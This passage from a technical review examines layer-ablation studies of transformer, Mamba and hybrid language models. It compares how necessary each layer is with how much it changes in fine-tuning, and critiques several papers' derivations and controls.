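Plasticity doesn't reliably identify the best layers to train, either. When Abbes and colleagues trained only the six most plastic layers of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice tests averaged 47.1%, compared with 54.9% for the six least plastic. Plasticity was more useful for predicting forgetting in transformers. They trained the same few layers on one task and then another, and measured how much perplexity on the first task rose. In transformers, it rose by a factor of 3.24 with the most plastic layers and 2.33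 with the least plastic. In state-space models, the factors were nearly equal, at 2.11 and 2.00.

### From a missing output to a rise in loss

Abbes and colleagues derive an approximation for necessity that shows how later layers enter into it. In the notation of the first section, bypassing layer l removes its output from the stream, which changes the stream by

δ_l = −f_l(h_(l-1))

The next layer passes this change on through its skip connection and also writes something different because its input has changed. If the change is small, the difference in what it writes is roughly J_(l+1) δ_l. Here J_(l+1) is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the response of each output number to a small change in each input number. With I as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, the change after layer l+1 is

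δ_(l+1) ≈ (I + J_(l+1)) δ_l

Every later layer multiplies the change in the same way. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the final stream, meaning how fast the loss rises as each number in that stream increases. Then

necessity of layer l ≈ −g · (I + J_L) … (I + J_(l+1)) f_l(h_(l-1))

averaged over inputs. The minus sign is there because the ablation takes the output away. Abbes and colleagues leave it out of their printed formula, which would give helpful layers negative scores.

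Multiplying out the brackets separates the direct effect from the indirect one. With two later layers, numbered 2 and 3, the product is

(I + J_3)(I + J_2) = I + J_2 + J_3 + J_3 J_2

The I term gives the direct effect of layer 1's output, which reaches the end unchanged. The other terms give its indirect effects through layer 2, layer 3 or both. When the stream is a single number, the Jacobians are the multipliers from the three-block network and the product is the inflation factor.

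An early layer has more brackets in its product, but the result isn't necessarily larger. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the loss depends only on the second. Layer 1 writes 1 into the first coordinate. If layer 2 copies half of that into the second coordinate, bypassing layer 1 changes the second coordinate by 0.5, and the whole effect is indirect. If layer 2 instead erases the first coordinate, bypassing layer 1 doesn't change the loss. Abbes and colleagues describe the formula as a structural bias towards early layers, and rely on measurements to show that bypassing early layers does have a larger effect in transformers.

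*AG-REPA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same product for a transformer that generates audio, and gives the same warning. It then switches off the transformer's layers one at a time. Layers 1 to 3 strongly influenced the output throughout generation, layers 6 to 12 became important partway through, and layers 16 to 24 mattered little.

The approximation also leaves out damage from unfamiliar inputs, because it uses each layer's response to small changes around its normal input. In the version of the three-block network where block 3 writes −1 outside its training range, the formula predicts that removing block 1 will lower the output by 2, but the actual drop is 3.5.

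This makes the formula least trustworthy for layers that write a lot to the residual stream. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports such a layer in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that mixes attention with a recurrent alternative. Removing the first layer of this model is far from a small change, because that layer changed the stream by about twice the stream's own length, while the other layers averaged between 0.5 and 0.6 times its length.

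Abbes and colleagues add a proof that the early half of a transformer must have at least a certain share of the total necessity:

κ / (κ + L(1 + β)^L)

L is the number of layers, β limits the size of the Jacobians, and κ is roughly the size of layer 0's output relative to any other layer's. The proof therefore assumes that layer 0 may write more than the rest. Even so, with 28 layers, κ = 10 and β = 0.1, the early half's guaranteed minimum share is only 2.4%, compared with the 50% it would have if all layers were equally necessary.

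### What the controls establish

For the eight transformers with up to 14B parameters, leaving layer 0 out of both rankings changed the average alignment score from −0.39 to −0.35. Every score stayed negative, so layer 0 isn't the only layer on which the rankings disagree. Qwen3-14B's score became slightly more negative.

This control could not have changed the scores much, because a rank correlation does not measure how far the top layer is ahead of the others. In a 28-layer model, a layer that comes first in one ranking and last in the other contributes only about −0.10 to the correlation. Qwen3-0.6B's score moved by 0.09, close to that limit. But layer 0 accounted for 89% of the damage in that model, so the disagreement that remains after the control is over layers that share the other 11%.

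The remaining layers with high necessity were not always early either. The layers whose removal hurt most were typically 0, 7, 11 to 13 and 24 in Qwen3-4B, and 0, 13 to 19, 35 and 73 in Llama-3.1-70B. Abbes and colleagues label this pattern "Scattered + L0", and it matches the results of the deletion sweeps.

Another possible problem is that LoRA changes only some of the matrices in a layer, while a bypass removes the whole layer. To check this, Abbes and colleagues compared attention with attention and MLPs with MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations stayed negative, at −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for MLPs. In Qwen3-8B, they were −0.07 and +0.15, so the control supports the main result only for Llama.

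The most convincing control replaces LoRA with training of all the weights. The alignment score kept the same sign in all 13 models tested, and Qwen3-14B's score became more clearly negative, at −0.23. The choice of LoRA therefore doesn't explain the contrast between transformers and Mamba.

But these controls all use the same ablation. The study doesn't measure direct effects or try a less disruptive replacement value, so layer 0's 60% may still include damage from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs.

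### Why Mamba might differ

Abbes and colleagues argue that Mamba's profile differs because every Mamba layer reads the current token directly through a learned gate, so no single layer has to bring the input into the network. As a second reason, they argue that Mamba's recurrence limits how far a disturbance spreads.

Mamba's design doesn't support the claim about the gate. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the architecture, describes a single block repeated with normalisation and residual connections. *Zamba* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) writes the update as the old stream plus the block's response to the normalised stream, just as in a transformer. A block at layer 30 computes its gate from the stream, which by then contains the outputs of 30 earlier layers. The block has no separate connection to the original token. An early layer can therefore change the input to every later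 Mamba block, and the Jacobian formula applies to Mamba too.

The argument about recurrence confuses movement between tokens with movement between layers. The recurrence runs from one token to the next within a layer. Its limits keep the layer's memory of old tokens from growing without bound, but they don't determine what happens to a disturbance as it moves from one layer to the next.

The assumptions in a formal version of the argument don't support its conclusion that necessity should be split almost evenly between the two halves of a deep Mamba-style network. The argument assumes that each layer's necessity has an upper limit, which shrinks with the layer's distance from the output. If this limit halved with each step back from the output, and every layer's necessity were at its limit, the later half of the network would have nearly all the necessity.

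The original Zamba model comes closer to what Abbes and colleagues describe. It consists mainly of Mamba blocks, with an attention block after every six, and each attention block reads the original embeddings alongside the current stream. Glorioso and colleagues found that including the embeddings consistently improved the model, perhaps because the stream doesn't preserve early information well enough. Abbes and colleagues propose testing their theory directly by training a transformer that receives the embeddings again at every layer, but they haven't done so. If the theory is right, necessity and plasticity should no longer be forced to opposite ends of the network.

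Some of the difference in layer 0's share may come from what counts as a layer. A Mamba block combines the roles of attention and an MLP. *Mamba* uses two blocks to match the parameters of one transformer layer, so bypassing one block removes about half as many parameters as bypassing a transformer layer. Removing neighbouring Mamba blocks in pairs would make the comparison fairer.

The Qwen and Llama models also come from different developers than the Mamba models and used different training data. Pythia would be a better match, since its models used the same training text, tokenizer and amount of training as the original Mamba models. Comparing those two families would show whether the contrast depends on the architecture.

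Residual addition alone cannot explain why ablating layer 0 does so much damage in transformers. Mamba also has a residual stream that many later layers read, but layer 0 accounts for less than a tenth of the ablation damage in its largest models. Later layers in a transformer must depend on layer 0 in some additional way, perhaps because it acts as an extended embedding.

### Early layers in hybrid models

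Zamba2-2.7B contains both attention and Mamba blocks, so Abbes and colleagues could compare them within one model. Nine of its 54 layers (16.7%) are attention blocks. These received 36.3% of the total update with LoRA and 31.6% when all weights were trained, but accounted for only 10.4% of the necessity. The 45 Mamba blocks accounted for the other 89.6%. Abbes and colleagues conclude that the model's near-zero alignment score (+0.05) is an average of a transformer-like part and a Mamba-like part.

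These shares compare block types, not early layers with late ones. The attention blocks are spread through the network, but the first is at position 6, so all the layers before it are Mamba blocks. If the first layer has high necessity because it comes first, that necessity is counted in the Mamba share. Separate alignment scores for the 9 attention blocks and the 45 Mamba blocks would test the conclusion more directly.

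The attention blocks also share weights. *The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2.7B model alternates between two sets of attention weights. Each set therefore receives training signals from four or five positions, which could make its update larger for reasons unrelated to where the model can best learn. Bypassing one position leaves the same weights in use at the others.

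In the original Zamba, an attention block's output goes only into the next Mamba block and isn't added to the residual stream. If Zamba2 keeps that arrangement, its attention blocks have no direct effect, and their necessity depends entirely on how the Mamba blocks respond.

Borobia and colleagues found strong early-layer dominance in another hybrid, Falcon-H1-0.5B. Each of its 36 blocks runs a Mamba-style path and an attention path in parallel and adds both results to the stream. The researchers zeroed one kind of path in a third of the blocks at a time and tested the model on four-option MMLU exam questions and GSM8K math problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

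| Paths removed | MMLU without Mamba paths | MMLU without attention paths | GSM8K without Mamba paths | GSM8K without attention paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 56.8 | 40 | 40 |
| Early third | 25.5 | 27.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Middle third | 45.4 | 44.1 | 28 | 0 |
| Late third | 53.8 | 55.3 | 16 | 26 |

Removing the early Mamba paths reduced MMLU accuracy to about the level of guessing, while removing the late ones reduced it by only 3 points. In tests of single layers, removing the first Mamba path also did more damage than removing any other part. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that state-space layers have no privileged starting point. The order was different on GSM8K, where removing the late Mamba paths did more damage than removing the middle ones, although that comparison used only 50 problems.

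The first layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses a recurrent form of attention, was similarly fragile. Borobia and colleagues removed five random sets of six layers, one set at a time. Removing the set that included layer 0 raised perplexity from 7.6 to 204,370, while removing the others raised it to about 350 on average. But on exam questions, removing attention layer 15 did slightly more harm than removing layer 0. All of these results measure total effects.

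### Layers 0 and 39 of a small Mamba model

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked more closely at what one early layer does in the 48-layer Mamba-370m, using a harder version of the name task. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model has to name Lucas as the recipient.

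They zeroed each layer's output and, in another experiment, replaced each layer's input with the input that layer received on a prompt with a different name. Layers 0 and 39 looked essential in both experiments. By these scores alone, the two layers seem equally central to the task.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then asked which layers need to move information between tokens. A Mamba layer does this through its memory and a short convolution that combines each token with the few before it. They fed data from the altered prompt into the convolution in every layer, which also corrupted what reached the memory. Next they restored one layer at a time, choosing whichever improved accuracy most each time, until the model was right about 90% of the time. They repeated this for each prompt template and each way of changing the names.

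All the resulting sets included layers 15 and 39, but 82% omitted layer 0. So for most prompts, layer 0 didn't need to mix name-specific information across tokens. Its importance under removal must come mainly from processing each token separately, as MLP0 does in GPT-2 small. The test doesn't rule out mixing that happens the same way on both prompts, and all the names were single tokens, so layer 0 may still combine the pieces of longer words.

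Ensign and Garriga-Alonso searched for the connections the model needs and found a similar result. In the connections they kept, layer 0 sends information about at least one name to 38 of the 47 later layers, so removing it disturbs the input of most later layers at once.

Layer 39 has only eight layers after it, so its high score can't come from a long chain of later layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that changing the representation of a name inside this layer made the model switch to the new name more than 95% of the time. But the layer's role may not be specific to names, since Abbes and colleagues found layers 0 and 39 among the most necessary in the same model across their own tasks.

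### Networks with several residual streams

Some recent transformers have several residual streams instead of one. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output to all of them in different amounts, and the streams mix between layers. Removing a layer changes all the streams, so an ordinary layer ablation can't show which stream carried the information.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, developed a method for such networks and tried it on a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. They first run the model normally and save the streams and the weights that mix them. At a chosen layer, they set two streams to zero and measure the KL divergence from the normal predictions. They then restore one of the two and calculate

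recovery = 1 − (divergence with one stream restored) / (divergence with both at zero)

The mixing weights stay at their saved values throughout. Otherwise the ablation would also change how the model routes information between streams.

Restoring stream 0 after zeroing streams 0 and 2 recovered 80.6% of the divergence on average over layers, and restoring stream 2 recovered 74.8%, so either could largely substitute for the other. When streams 1 and 3 were zeroed, restoring stream 3 recovered 82.4% and restoring stream 1 recovered 66.6%, although the two streams' contents looked similar.

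The method reveals backups that removing a single stream would miss, much as ablating several heads does in GPT-2 small. It doesn't correct the scores of early layers, because a stream contains contributions from every layer before the ablation point.
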